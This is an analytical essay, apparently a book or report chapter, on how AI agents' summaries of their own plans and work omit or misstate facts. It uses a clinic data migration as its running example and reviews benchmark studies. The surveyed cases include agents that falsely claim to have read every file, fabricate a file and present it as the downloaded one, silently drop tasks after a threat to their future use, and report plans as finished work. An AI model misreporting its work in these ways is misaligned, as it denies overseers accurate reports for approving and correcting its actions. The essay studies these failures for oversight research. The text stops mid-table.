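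The effects of the first three changes can overlap. A longer summary will eventually include a step that the planner ranks too low, and a planner that learns its reader is new to data migration may also rank the steps differently. Testing each change separately, many times, would show which makes the most difference. If doubling the length restores adverse and ordinary steps equally often, length is enough to explain the omissions. If it restores mostly ordinary steps, something else is causing the planner to rank the adverse ones low.

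Unlike the others, the fourth change alters the news and leaves the request alone. The *HIGHLIGHTS* rule measures a decision's importance by the gap between its best and worst options, whichever one the agent picks. A planner that ranked steps this way would mention the decision about the logs equally often whether it saved them or deleted them. If a planner's summaries mention the logs in 80% of the runs where it saves them and 20% of the runs where it deletes them, this kind of ranking can't explain the difference. Length can't explain it either, provided the two versions of the step take about as many words to describe. A wrong estimate of the reader could explain it only if the planner expected her to care more about good news than bad.

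Such a result would show that the model omits things selectively, but not why. It could have learned to put good news first from the proposals in its training text or from later training on ratings. Developers could check by running the test on the same model before and after the ratings training. A gap between saved and deleted logs that appeared or widened during that training would point to the reward, while one that was already there and did not grow would point to imitation.

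## What AI agents omit and misstate when they report their own work

To compare how agents summarize plans that save the logs and plans that delete them, researchers would need many summaries written under controlled conditions. The closest evidence so far comes from agents' reports on their own work, which researchers can check against the action log for omissions and unsupported claims.

Most of these studies use coding agents, and none examines summaries of plans awaiting approval. But the agents were describing their own work, usually with the record of it still in the context window. This is close to the situation in the second premise, where the reporter has all the information it must report.

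### How much a short report can mention

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, by Obada Kraishan and Kulsawasd Jitkajornwanich, uses SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers work with coding agents on their own projects. The researchers had a language model split each agent's final message into separate claims, and then matched each claim to at most one action in the log. They measured omission as the share of logged actions that no claim matched. Across the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log, omission averaged 0.906, with a median of 0.949, so the average report mentioned about one action in eleven.

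That sounds damning, but the length of the reports forces most of it. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. If each claim can match only one action, at least 55 of the 59 go unmentioned:

omission ≥ 1 − 4/59 ≈ 0.93

To bring omission down to 0.5, the agent would have to make 30 claims, and few developers would read them all. Only 62.7% of claims asserted an action, and most of the others asserted an outcome, such as a fixed bug. If only the action claims matched logged actions, a four-claim report would cover about 2.5 actions, and omission would be 0.96. The observed median falls between 0.93 and 0.96. This arithmetic is rough because the median report and the median log may come from different sessions, but it suggests that agents' choices about what to report explain little of the omission.

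The measure also gives no extra credit for a claim that covers several actions. If each sentence of the clinic's summary counted as one claim, the summary would score 0.9, even though it covers only 12 of the 40 steps.

A second measure, *recoverability*, has the same problem. The researchers gave a language model only the report, asked it to list the kinds of action the agent had taken, and scored the list from 0 to 1 against the log. The average score was 0.202 and the median 0.143. A list of four correct actions, scored against a log of 59, would get 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or about 0.13, so the typical report was about as informative as its length allowed.

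Agents' reports left out much of the work whether or not it needed correcting. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed code the agent had written, after adjusting for the number of actions and claims.

Comparing the reports with the log would show which actions were left out, and could show whether the omissions were selective. Of the 355,942 actions in the collection, 1,148 matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting whole folders or overwriting the shared copy of a project. These are the closest equivalent to the clinic's deleted access logs. If reports mentioned them less often than ordinary actions of similar size, that would suggest selective omission. The overall figure of 0.906 would barely change either way, because these commands make up only 0.3% of the actions.

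### Reports that follow the plan instead of the work

The same study provides more interesting evidence about plans. The researchers reduced each session's plan, log and report to sequences of six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then asked whether the report resembled the plan more than it resembled the log:

drift = (items shared by report and plan − items shared by report and log) / items in the report

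Shared items must appear in the same order, but other items can come between them. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, change it and run the tests. It reads the file and changes it twice but never runs the tests, then reports that it read the file, changed it and ran the tests. All three reported items appear in the plan and two appear in the log, so the drift is (3 − 2)/3, or about 0.33.

The median drift across 2,327 sessions was exactly zero, and drift was positive in 38.7% of them. But drift rose as the agent departed further from its plan, with a correlation of 0.55, and the association remained almost as strong after the researchers controlled for the lengths of the three sequences. When every planned step appeared in the log in the planned order, the median was below zero. When almost none did, nearly the whole distribution was higher, and reports typically resembled the abandoned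 plan more than the work the agent did.

Part of this pattern follows from the formula. Drift can be positive only if the agent departs from its plan, because when every planned step appears in the log in order, the report shares with the log anything it shares with the plan. Even reports picked at random from other sessions would probably show some increase, and comparing the real reports with them would show how much of the pattern remains beyond this effect. The six types are also so coarse that an agent that planned to edit one file and edited another would show no departure from its plan.

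Still, the pattern is plausible and would matter to the clinic. According to the plan summary, the agent will check every copied record against the original. If the agent ran short of time on Sunday and checked only a sample, but based its report on the plan, the manager would read on Monday that every record had been checked. The plan and the log would both be in the agent's context window, and the plan is much easier to turn into sentences. The researchers suggest that the agent may anchor its summary on the plan, or that training may favor a coherent story, but they cannot tell which from their data.

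SPADE-Bench, a 2026 benchmark by Yuyan Bu and colleagues, also compares plans with actions. It uses simulated tools and added pressure, and scores how far an agent's tool calls depart from its declared plan. The clinic's problem arises before the agent acts, because the agent could carry out all 40 steps exactly as planned and the manager would still not have heard about step 17.

### Reviews that skipped files and did not say so

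One way around the length problem is to check a single fact that any honest report should contain. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether agents asked to review collections of files were truthful about how much they had read. The test, OverclaimBench, has five tasks. Three involve code (a security audit, an infrastructure review and a decision on whether to release a payments service), one involves 240 mathematical proofs, and one 519 documents about a software team's backlog. The requests were neutral and asked the agent to describe the scope of its review.

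Twelve models each attempted every task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs. A file counted as touched if the output of the agent's tools included at least one line unique to that file. Even by this lenient measure, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). A language model then compared each of these incomplete reviews with the list of untouched files to determine what the agent had told the user.

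| What the agent did | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | – | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Left files untouched and admitted it | 152 | 19.6% | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |
| Left files untouched and did not disclose it | 213 | 27.5% | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Left files untouched and claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |

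A sensible reviewer might search a code collection for risky patterns and open only the files that match, so leaving files unread is not itself a fault in the report. The fault is letting the user think that the review was complete. Agents did this in 80.4% of incomplete reviews, and each model did it in more than half of its own.

The most extreme example is a review by Claude Sonnet 5, which opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. In a subtler case, GPT-5.6-terra reviewed 221 code modules and wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but it had not opened 85 of them, and a reader would wrongly conclude that it had read them all. One review by Claude Opus 5 did disclose its gaps, stating that it had read 74 of the proofs line by line and naming 113 unread ones as the main gap. An informative disclosure fits easily into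 a one-page report, so lack of space can't explain why the other reviews omitted it.

The split between false claims and undisclosed gaps is less certain than their total. When Smyth and colleagues repeated the judgment eight times for each incomplete review, all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases, and most of the disagreements were about whether a review had claimed completeness or only implied it. The rates also come from difficult tasks, which the researchers designed mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. They chose large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, so agents reviewing ten files would probably do much better.

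Delegation reduced the problem without making the remaining reports more honest. In 1,200 further runs with six models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the misleading share of those reviews rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Together, these figures imply that the share of all runs that misled the user fell from about 46% to about 30%. The misleading share of incomplete reviews could have risen because the agents became less candid, or because the gaps became smaller and easier to overlook. When subagents do the reading, the main agent may also not know which files they skipped.

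### Whether the agent had read what it missed

Before running the agents, Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four defects in each collection, such as a disabled fraud alarm or a payments function that checks permission only for the first account in a batch. The log shows whether the evidence for each defect reached the agent, so the study can compare how often agents reported defects with and without having seen the evidence, which most studies of omission cannot do. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and 1.8% of the others.

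Those two rates, combined with the counts in the table, show how many of the missed defects the agents had never fully read. The agents missed 1,702 of 3,420 defects and reported 1,718. If *R* is the number whose evidence the agent had read, then:

0.832 × *R* + 0.018 × (3,420 − *R*) = 1,718

This gives *R* ≈ 2,035, so the agents had not read the full evidence for the other 1,385 defects. They missed 98.2% of those, or about 1,360, which is about four fifths of all the misses. In the remaining fifth, about 342, they had read the full evidence but did not report the defect. (The same number appears in the first row of the table by coincidence.) The paper does not report this split, which is calculated here from the pooled rates. The 1,385 also include defects for which the agent had read part of the evidence, such as two of three relevant files.

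A defect in an unread file is a capacity error under the definition used here, because the agent could not have stated what it had not read. But the eight proprietary models had enough context to read every file. The largest collection was about 381,000 tokens, or 76% of the smallest context window among those models, and each of the other collections took up 27% or less. The researchers did not rule out context limits for the four open-weight models. In every run, the agent stopped on its own rather than being cut off.

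The omission formula assumed that *a*, the chance that an item is available to the summarizer, was fixed before the summary began. In these reviews, the agents lowered *a* themselves by leaving files unopened. A planner could also lower *a* by not looking up relevant facts. The clinic's agent, for example, could have checked which records a medical practice must keep before it decided to delete the access logs. If it didn't check, it wouldn't know about the legal risk, and its summary would leave that risk out.

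Unreported defects and unreported gaps in the review also need separate treatment. An agent that never opened a file could not have reported the defect in it, but it could have reported that it had not opened the file, which the user needed to know in order to trust the rest of the review or ask for more. Reviews with a disclosed gap missed defects at a higher rate than any other group, but their readers knew that a lack of reported defects did not mean there were none.

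The defects that agents read and still missed look more like errors in document summaries. When the researchers gave a model one of the faulty proofs alone and asked for a sign-off, some runs approved it after restating the faulty step correctly, replacing the weaker condition in the file with the one the standard argument needs. The same runs claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any. Smyth and colleagues offer the interpretation that the model may recognize a familiar argument and reconstruct it without checking the one on the page. This is similar to the hospital summary that attributed a dose increase to worsening diabetes, because in both cases the model wrote what such a text usually contains.

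### Claims that the work succeeded

The main question in a file review is what the agent read, whereas reports on ordinary programming work mostly describe what the agent changed and whether it works. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled reports from SWE-chat and compared their claims with everything the agent had done and seen up to that point. They labeled a claim unfaithful if the record contradicted it, or if it went beyond what the record established in some identifiable way. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained more than one.

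The true share in this sample could be higher, because the researchers did not count claims that the surviving record could not settle. It may not carry over to other settings, because SWE-chat covers developers who agreed to publish their sessions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* uses the same collection, so the two studies are not independent. It found a 35.3% rate of unsupported claims, but the model that judged the claims agreed poorly with hand coding and tended to favor the agent. Its authors drew no conclusions from this figure, which should not count as confirmation.

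Yang and colleagues also categorized a separate set of 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated success, 13.3% misreported observations, 12.4% gave faulty technical explanations, and 8.3% credited evidence to the wrong source or version, with some claims in more than one category. Overstated success probably makes up a smaller share of errors in reports generally, because users are more likely to notice and challenge a broken feature than a wrong explanation of why the old one failed.

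Most of these claims accompanied real work. In one case, the agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported that it was done. But it had uploaded the result to the main project, and the user was waiting for it in a contributor's separate copy. In another, the agent uploaded a fix and reported that the service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check was of the previous version, and the fix was not yet running. By the definitions used here, these are mostly unsupported claims rather than overclaims, because the agents had done the work they described but misstated what it achieved.

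It is difficult to say how much these agents knew when they wrote their reports. The log of the misplaced upload showed where the agent had sent the work, so the agent had the information. In another case, an agent added code to set up missing database tables and told the user that this ensured the tables would exist. When the user restarted the server and got the same error, the agent re-examined its code and discovered that the code skipped every instruction for creating a table. The agent had not known this when it wrote its report, but it had claimed a result it had not confirmed.

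An agent's admission after a challenge is weaker evidence of a selection error than the question test implies. The test assumes that an agent that gives the right answer when asked could have included it in its report. But agents made an average of 35 tool calls to handle a challenged claim, so many found the right answer by doing more work. An answer shows that the agent already had the information only if it is based on the record as it stood when the agent wrote the report.

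Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the records that preceded them, and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It found 59.7% of them, and 87.0% when it used a more detailed procedure based on the categories above. A strong model can thus detect most of these errors from what was already in the record. The agents that wrote the reports may not have been able to do the same, since GPT-6 Astra is probably stronger than most of them.

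Descriptions of finished code show a smaller problem, though the measure is cruder. When an agent proposes a change to a shared project, it submits a *pull request*, which contains the new code and a description for reviewers. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. They scored each description with a formula that compared its length with the amount of code changed, the file types it mentioned with those that changed, and its wording with the kind of task. By this measure, 406 descriptions (1.7%) clearly did not match the code.

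The gap between 1.7% and 37% does not mean agents are more honest in pull requests. The formula can catch a description that mentions new tests when no test file has changed, but not one that falsely claims a fix works. Even among the mismatches it was meant to find, it detected only 55% of those the researchers had identified by hand.

Gong and colleagues also read and classified 432 descriptions that matched the code only partly or not at all. In 45.4%, the description claimed changes that the code did not contain. In 22.0%, it understated the change, and in 18.8% it used generic or placeholder text. Some of the false descriptions may have started as plans. The researchers advise reviewers to check whether a pull request contains any changes at all, and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". A description written at the start and never revised would be another case of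 an agent reporting its plan as completed work.

### When something gets in the way

The agents in these studies could have finished the job. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested what agents report when they can't. They gave 11 models 200 tasks with a built-in obstacle, such as a broken file-reading tool, a file missing the required information, or a document to download that did not exist. The agents could always have answered honestly by saying what had gone wrong.

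In this study, a report is deceptive if it would lead a judge to think the task had succeeded, but a judge who saw the whole record would conclude that it had failed. This definition does not depend on intent, and it covers both false claims and omissions. When the file-reading tool was broken, agents gave an answer without reporting the failure in 27.5% of runs for GPT-4.1 and up to 97.5% for Kimi-k2, with the other models in between. In other tasks, the agent could not open the requested file, but the same folder contained one with a similar name. GLM-4.5 used the substitute without saying so in 90% of cases. Some models created a file and presented it as the downloaded one.

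These agents had received an error message from the tool, so they had direct evidence that it had failed. However, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave better. Some tasks also required a fixed format, such as a multiple-choice answer, and Guo and colleagues found that strict formats made deceptive reports much more common. An agent that may reply only with a letter from A to D cannot mention a broken tool. The clinic's four-sentence limit is looser, but a developer who sets such a limit should leave the agent room to report problems.

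*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in simulated everyday applications, such as email, shopping and music. Its 477 versions of 257 tasks each added some pressure that conflicted with the user's request, such as an instruction from an apparent authority, a threat to the agent's future use, a damaged file, or a limit on how often the agent could query a service. A language model compared what each agent told the user with what the agent had seen and done by that point. The share of runs it judged deceptive ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 24.84% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across all nine models, it judged 424 of 4,080 runs deceptive, or about 10% (my calculation).

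In one task, agents had to forward an email with a return label attached, but they could not read the attachment. One agent told the user this. Another created a text file with the original file name, sent it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher for completing the task, so training on such scores would reward the false report.

The benchmark separates false claims from concealment, which means leaving out a material fact the agent knew from a report that implies completeness or should have included that fact. In total, the cases the judge could classify include 343 false claims, 69 concealments and 2 cases of evasive wording. One concealment closely resembles selective omission. A user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add some songs to a music library and remove others. The model added the songs but abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its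 future eligibility. It then marked the job complete and reported the additions without mentioning the removals.

Zhang and colleagues report these rates only for tasks with added pressure, so the rates are not estimates for ordinary work. Gemini 3.8 Flash was both the judge and one of the models tested. The researchers also took 24 tasks in which Gemini 3.8 Flash had deceived the user after an authority's notice arrived at the start, and delayed the notice by two turns. The model then deceived the user in 12 of 23 runs. Some of that fall is probably chance, because the researchers had selected the tasks for their deceptive outcomes. An agent may also give more weight to an instruction that arrives before it has a plan.

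### False claims from agents with the record in view

Three of the studies separate false claims from omissions, although each defines them for its own setting.

| Setting | False claims | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete file reviews | 409 | 213 |
| Application tasks under pressure | 343 | 69 |
| Mismatched pull-request descriptions | 45.4% | 22.0% |

False claims outnumber omissions by about two to one in the first and third rows and by five to one in the second. The studies probably undercount omissions, because AI judges notice false statements more easily than missing facts and each study counts only certain omissions. The file reviews, for instance, count an undisclosed gap in reading but not the many other things that a one-page report leaves out. The table therefore shows that false claims are common in agents' reports on their own work, but not that they are more common than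 omissions.

The three-premise argument did not predict this. If it were a complete explanation, an informed reporter's only errors would be omissions.

A defender of the argument could reply that these agents were not fully informed. This is correct for the database repair, because the agent was wrong about its own code. It is also partly true of claims about success in general, since an agent may not have checked whether its fix works. A plan summary has less room for this kind of error, because the planner can know that step 31 creates an account for the vendor without running anything.

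The reply works less well for the file reviews. Which files an agent has opened is one of the simplest facts about its work, and its tool calls contained the answer. Misremembering might explain why an agent claimed to have read 221 modules when the true number was 175, but it is hard to see how it could explain a claim to have read 240 proofs after opening one. The researchers did not question the agents afterwards, to avoid signaling that they were running a test, so nobody knows how many would have given the right number if asked. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) found in *The Agent Knew* that showing agents the true log of their actions only slightly reduced one kind of false report, so having the record in view may not help much.

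The third premise uses the word "choice" only for leaving out something the agent could have stated, so it does not cover false claims, even if the agents chose to make them. They may not have chosen to, since an agent could have claimed to have read every file because reviews usually contain such a sentence, without weighing whether it was true. At the clinic, even a planner with all 40 steps in its context window could omit step 31 and also write that only clinic staff will have access to the new system.

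## Which document-summary errors should recur in self-summaries

Work reports and plan summaries are both self-summaries, but the evidence about work reports applies only partly to plan summaries. Unlike a work report, a plan summary has no action log to check it against, and the clinic's manager reads it before the agent acts. The agent still needs her approval at that point, so any learned habit of pleasing readers could affect what she allows it to do.

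### From work reports to plan summaries

A plan summary can mix statements that need different kinds of checking:

- "The plan makes two backups" describes the plan, so the manager can look it up in the plan file.
- "I have confirmed that the new system accepts every type of record" describes something the agent did while planning. The log of its tool calls from that stage would show whether it did.
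- "Staff can edit records again from Monday morning" is a prediction, which nobody can check before Monday.

The findings on file reviews apply almost directly to agents' claims about the investigation they usually do before planning. If an agent opens a third of the folders on the old server and tells the manager it has examined the server, it makes the same error as the agents that claimed to have read files they had never opened. Overstated claims of success carry over less well, because a plan has no results yet. The summary can still sound more confident than the plan, for example by promising that staff will be editing on Monday when the plan only aims for that.

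Plans also change after approval. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that shows the user its plan to approve or send back for revision. If a failed test later reveals a deeper problem, the agent can have its planner revise the plan mid-job. The summary the clinic's manager approved on Friday could then describe a plan the agent replaced on Saturday.

An agent may have two plans from the beginning. In 535 of the sessions in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, the agent had both a formal task list and a plan in ordinary prose. Their agreement was only 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1. The task lists tended to follow the user's request, while the prose plans covered the next few steps in the code. A summary could describe one plan accurately and leave out most of the other.

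### Studies of people approving plans and actions

No published study seems to have given people an agent's summary of its own plan, varied what the summary omitted, and recorded whether they approved the plan. In the closest studies, people saw either a whole plan or a single action.

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and carried it out in a simulation, and the researchers varied how far people could intervene at each stage. Intervening helped people repair flawed plans, although it sometimes made a plan worse. It did not make their trust better match whether the results were right. The researchers suspect that plausible plans misled people into trusting an agent that was wrong. These participants could read every step, while someone who reads only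 a summary has less information, and the summary can sound just as plausible.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested something closer to the clinic's problem. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Several steps later, the agent asks for permission to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless. The agent describes the action correctly but omits the fact that makes it unacceptable, which is that it built the file from the raw invoice rows the user wanted to keep private.

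Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions. The researchers assigned each volunteer to one of four approval screen designs.

| What the screen showed | Violating requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Description and exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
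| Also the user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the estimated gain of 7.9 percentage points has a range that includes zero. The study is exploratory, with 20 people per design and no preregistered analysis plan. All the consequence statements were correct, so the study does not show what happens when a summary misstates or omits the consequence. Still, people who saw a true but incomplete description approved more than half of the requests they should have refused. The clinic's summary is longer than those descriptions, but it is also incomplete.

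Other studies suggest that readers will not make up for this by checking more carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 202 developers. Among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Of the 290 user reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 31 involved approval prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Yet software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) considered an action's consequences and whether they could reverse it when deciding whether to permit it. The clinic's manager would want to know the same two things about step 17.

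### Additions and dropped qualifiers

Additions should recur in self-summaries because they come mainly from generating text. A model writes the sentence that usually comes next, and it can do this whether or not it wrote the source. The clinic's agent might write that staff will receive a reminder on Friday, because migration plans often include one, although none of the 40 steps sends it. In a plan summary, an addition like this works as a promise. The agent could keep it by adding a step, but if nobody compares the summary with the plan, staff will arrive on Saturday without a reminder.

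Self-summaries may contain fewer additions from outside the source than studies of long documents suggest. *HALoGEN* (2025) examined 100 wrong statements in summaries by the more capable models it tested. It attributed 83% of them to mishandling the source and 17% to facts from outside it, and one small model produced 11 of those 17. Deng and colleagues found a much higher share of additions in summaries of novels, but their method probably inflated it, and a plan is much shorter than a novel. Additions should still recur, but probably at a modest rate in strong models, and an instruction to stay within the plan may reduce them further.

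Dropped qualifiers should recur too, and the evidence for this is better. Models dropped them even from one-page abstracts and single sentences, so a short source offers little protection. Agents also dropped users' restrictions when they summarized their own work during compaction. In a plan, a qualifier often limits what the agent may do. Suppose step 22 copies former patients' records "only after the manager has confirmed how long the clinic must keep them". A summary that says only that the agent copies these records omits the one part of the step that requires the manager to do something.

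Nobody has measured how often plan summaries lose such conditions. They might lose fewer because the planner wrote the condition itself and may treat it as part of the step. But the agents that lost restrictions in compaction had those restrictions in their context, and in some tests they had written the rest of the history too.

### Mixed-up entities and errors late in the text

Mixed-up entities and relations come mostly from misreading the source, so they should be less common in self-summaries. A 40-step plan mentions few people and systems, and a frontier model can read it reliably. Having written the plan probably helps little, since any other model summarizing the same file would have the same advantage.

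The remaining errors would be hard to catch, because the important relations in a plan are the order of its steps and the conditions that connect them, and models are weak at checking these. *LongNovel* (2026) tested models on finding planted errors in summaries of novels. Some models found around 80% of wrong events or numbers, but every model had the most trouble with altered order and causes. If the clinic's summary put the deletion of files after the final check, when the plan puts it before, a model asked to check the summary might well miss the error.

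According to *Averaging Bias* (2026), people who rate a whole summary as faithful or unfaithful tend to go by their overall impression, although a single false sentence should make it unfaithful. They could therefore rate a summary as faithful when three of its sentences are correct and a fourth reverses two steps.

Errors that build up late in a long output should mostly be absent from a four-sentence summary, which is too short for them to develop. Yang and colleagues found this effect in long summaries by small models, and Belem and colleagues found that later points in a bulleted summary were less often accurate than earlier ones, although the top three points showed the opposite pattern. They also noticed that GPT-4o and a Gemini model tended to end with one or two "takeaways". A reassuring general sentence at the end of a plan summary would be similar.

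The plan itself, however, is a long output. Public examples of agents' plans average 876 words, and some exceed 5,000. If a model relies more on its own text and less on its source as it writes, step 31 is more likely than step 3 to depart from what the clinic asked for or what the agent found on the server. The summary could then reproduce step 31 perfectly, and comparing the summary with the plan would not reveal the error. This is an inference from summarization experiments, and researchers would need to check it by grading the early and late steps of real plans.

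### Decisive details that look unimportant

Document summaries omit facts that look minor in the source but matter to the reader. These omissions should recur in self-summaries because they result from how the model ranks facts by importance, but the ranking is likely to change. A model summarizing a document favors what looks central to the text, while a planner summarizing its own plan may favor what affects whether the plan succeeds. For example, it might mention the choice of database format but omit the access logs.

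The best evidence that agents omit things they could have stated comes from work reports. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned facts from the records of 37 coding tasks into 4,799 questions. They put the questions to the agents themselves, using copies of their sessions paused at the same point, and to another model that saw only the users' instructions and the agents' reports. The agents answered 93.6% correctly, and the other model answered 52.0% correctly. Since the agents missed only 6.4% of the questions, they could have supplied at least 41.6 of the 48 percentage points that the reports failed to convey. By the question test, selection errors account for at least about 87% of that loss.

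Many of the questions concern details that a supervisor would not need, such as what each test script did. But on the 125 sampled questions that two AI models both judged relevant to supervision, a reader of the reports still scored 55.3%, compared with 91.4% for a reader with the full record. In one case, an agent working on the web framework Django found that changing a password could cause a server error for someone logged in on another device if the site used certain custom user accounts. Its reports did not convey that condition.

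Two people examined a sample of the missing information and judged that the report mentioned 55% to 59% of it without enough detail and did not mention 34% to 42% of it at all. "The agent removes old files after the transfer" would be an example of a mention without enough detail. Adding supporting detail helped readers answer the questions, but adding a bare mention of a missing fact did not.

These agents were reporting on work, but *Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh et al., 2026) examines omissions made just before a user's decision. In one of its simulated shops, a customer asks an agent to cancel a garden hose from an order, but the system can cancel only whole orders. One version of the agent explains this, and the customer keeps the order. Another version, which has to write private reasoning before each reply, asks her to confirm the cancellation without mentioning the limit, and she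 confirms.

Li and colleagues compared 214 pairs of failed and successful runs like these, with another model playing the customer. The facts most often missing from the failed runs were limits on what the customer could do and corrections of something the customer wrongly believed. When the researchers rewrote one message to include the missing facts, the agent's next change to the order or booking became correct in 11.7% of the failed cases, compared with 6.1% when they made the message longer without adding those facts. The effect on the final outcome was much smaller, so omissions explain only some of the failures.

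It is less certain whether such omissions favor approval. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate apps through the screen in situations where a step would harm someone, for instance because of a pregnancy. In one set of tasks, Kimi K3 took the harmful step in 38.1% of runs, and in 37.8% of runs it did so without mentioning the risk in any message. The other models mostly did not mention it either. Some of these omissions may be capacity errors, because an agent that had not connected the person's condition with the step could not have warned anyone.

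Agents can also be candid about their own adverse actions. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents acting for employees sometimes revealed information they should have kept private. Researchers read the reasoning behind 38 such cases and found that the agent usually told its employee what it had revealed, but understated it in about five. Those agents were reporting something they had already done and did not need permission for, unlike a planner that must disclose the vendor's account before it can proceed. Nobody has tested the two situations side by side.

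### Drift toward the expected story

A model summarizing a patient's record supplied the usual reason for a higher dose of medication, and coding agents' reports matched their plans more closely as the work departed from those plans. In both cases, the summary moved toward a story that was easy to tell. A plan summary has no completed work to drift away from, so the same tendency should instead pull it toward the most available stories, which are the user's request and the typical plan of its kind.

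If the manager asked for a safe move with no disruption, it is easy to write a summary about safety and continuity, and a sentence about losing something fits badly in it. Li and colleagues' results offer indirect support. Corrections of the user's mistaken beliefs were among the facts most often missing from failed conversations, so agents at least sometimes leave those beliefs uncorrected. The manager believes that a migration keeps everything, and she will go on believing it unless she reads otherwise in the summary. This is the least tested of the predictions, because no study has measured whether plan summaries follow the request more closely than the plan.

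### Gaps that documents do not have

A document summary can be complete if it covers what the document contains, but a plan summary may also need to cover things that are not in the plan, including the alternatives the planner rejected and the aims it assumed.

Written plans usually leave out risks and rejected alternatives. In *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) sorted the sections of 85 plan files from public software projects into nine categories. Implementation steps appeared in 54 files, the files to change in 46, and tests in 40. No category covered risks or rejected alternatives, although either could appear in the sections on design constraints and decisions, which 21 files had. The sample is narrow, since 66 of the plans came from one project, and the project records do not show whether an agent or a developer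 drafted each plan. But if an agent's plan follows this pattern, the manager would not learn from even a perfect summary of it that the agent could have exported the logs.

Unstated aims can change the result without any step looking wrong. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave Codex a research task whose plan named two measures to improve, accuracy and recall (the share of relevant cases that a system finds), without giving either priority. Codex asked which mattered more only with an added review step that looked for important choices the plan left open, and the user chose accuracy. The researchers picked this as one of five cases to illustrate their method, so it shows that the gap can occur and that a review can close it, but not how often either happens. In the clinic, the unstated aim might be to finish by Monday even if that meant losing old data.

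Documents contain conditions too, but a condition that triggers a step in a plan authorizes an action instead of limiting a claim. Suppose step 33 of the clinic's plan lets the vendor edit patient records if more than 50 fail to load. By approving the plan, the manager approves those edits too, although they may never happen. A planner that ranks steps by their expected effect on the work would rank this one low because it is unlikely, so its summary might omit it. A document summarizer might omit an unlikely event for similar reasons, but the reader would not be approving any action.

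### The verdicts together

The table shows what to expect of each pattern in plan summaries compared with document summaries. The last column gives the strength of the evidence for each prediction, not the size of the error.

| Pattern | Main cause | Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions from outside the source | Writing what usually comes next | Recur, probably less often in strong models; act as promises | Moderate, from documents and work reports |
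| Mixed-up entities and relations | Mostly misreading | Shrink; errors in order and conditions remain hard to catch | Moderate for the cause, none from plans |
| Errors late in a long output | Relying on text already written | Shrink in short summaries; may move into the plan | Weak, mainly small models |
| Dropped qualifiers | Preference for simple general statements | Recur, and can remove limits on the agent | Fairly strong, from documents and compaction |
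| Omission of decisive details | Ranking by importance | Change form, from what is central to the text to what matters to the planner | Strong that agents omit what they could state; weak on the new ranking |
| Drift toward the expected story | Following a familiar account | Change form, toward the request or a typical plan | Weak |
| Rejected alternatives and unstated aims | The plan does not record them | New | Suggestive, from plan files and single cases |
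| Conditions that trigger a later step | Low ranking of unlikely events | Partly new, because approval covers them | Weak |

### A summary with no false sentence

The errors that should shrink are the easier ones to check, because a reader or a program can compare each sentence with the plan. A summary can pass that comparison and still leave the manager with the wrong idea. Suppose that the clinic's two backups hold only patient records, and that every account on the new system carries its holder's name. The agent could then write:

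> The plan moves every patient record to the new system over one weekend. It makes two backups first, and if a check fails, the clinic goes back to the old server. Everyone who can open records on the new system has a named account. Along the way, the agent frees up space on the old server, and the transfer vendor stands by to fix faults.

Each sentence is true of the plan.

| Statement | What the manager would probably believe | What the plan does |
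|---|---|---|
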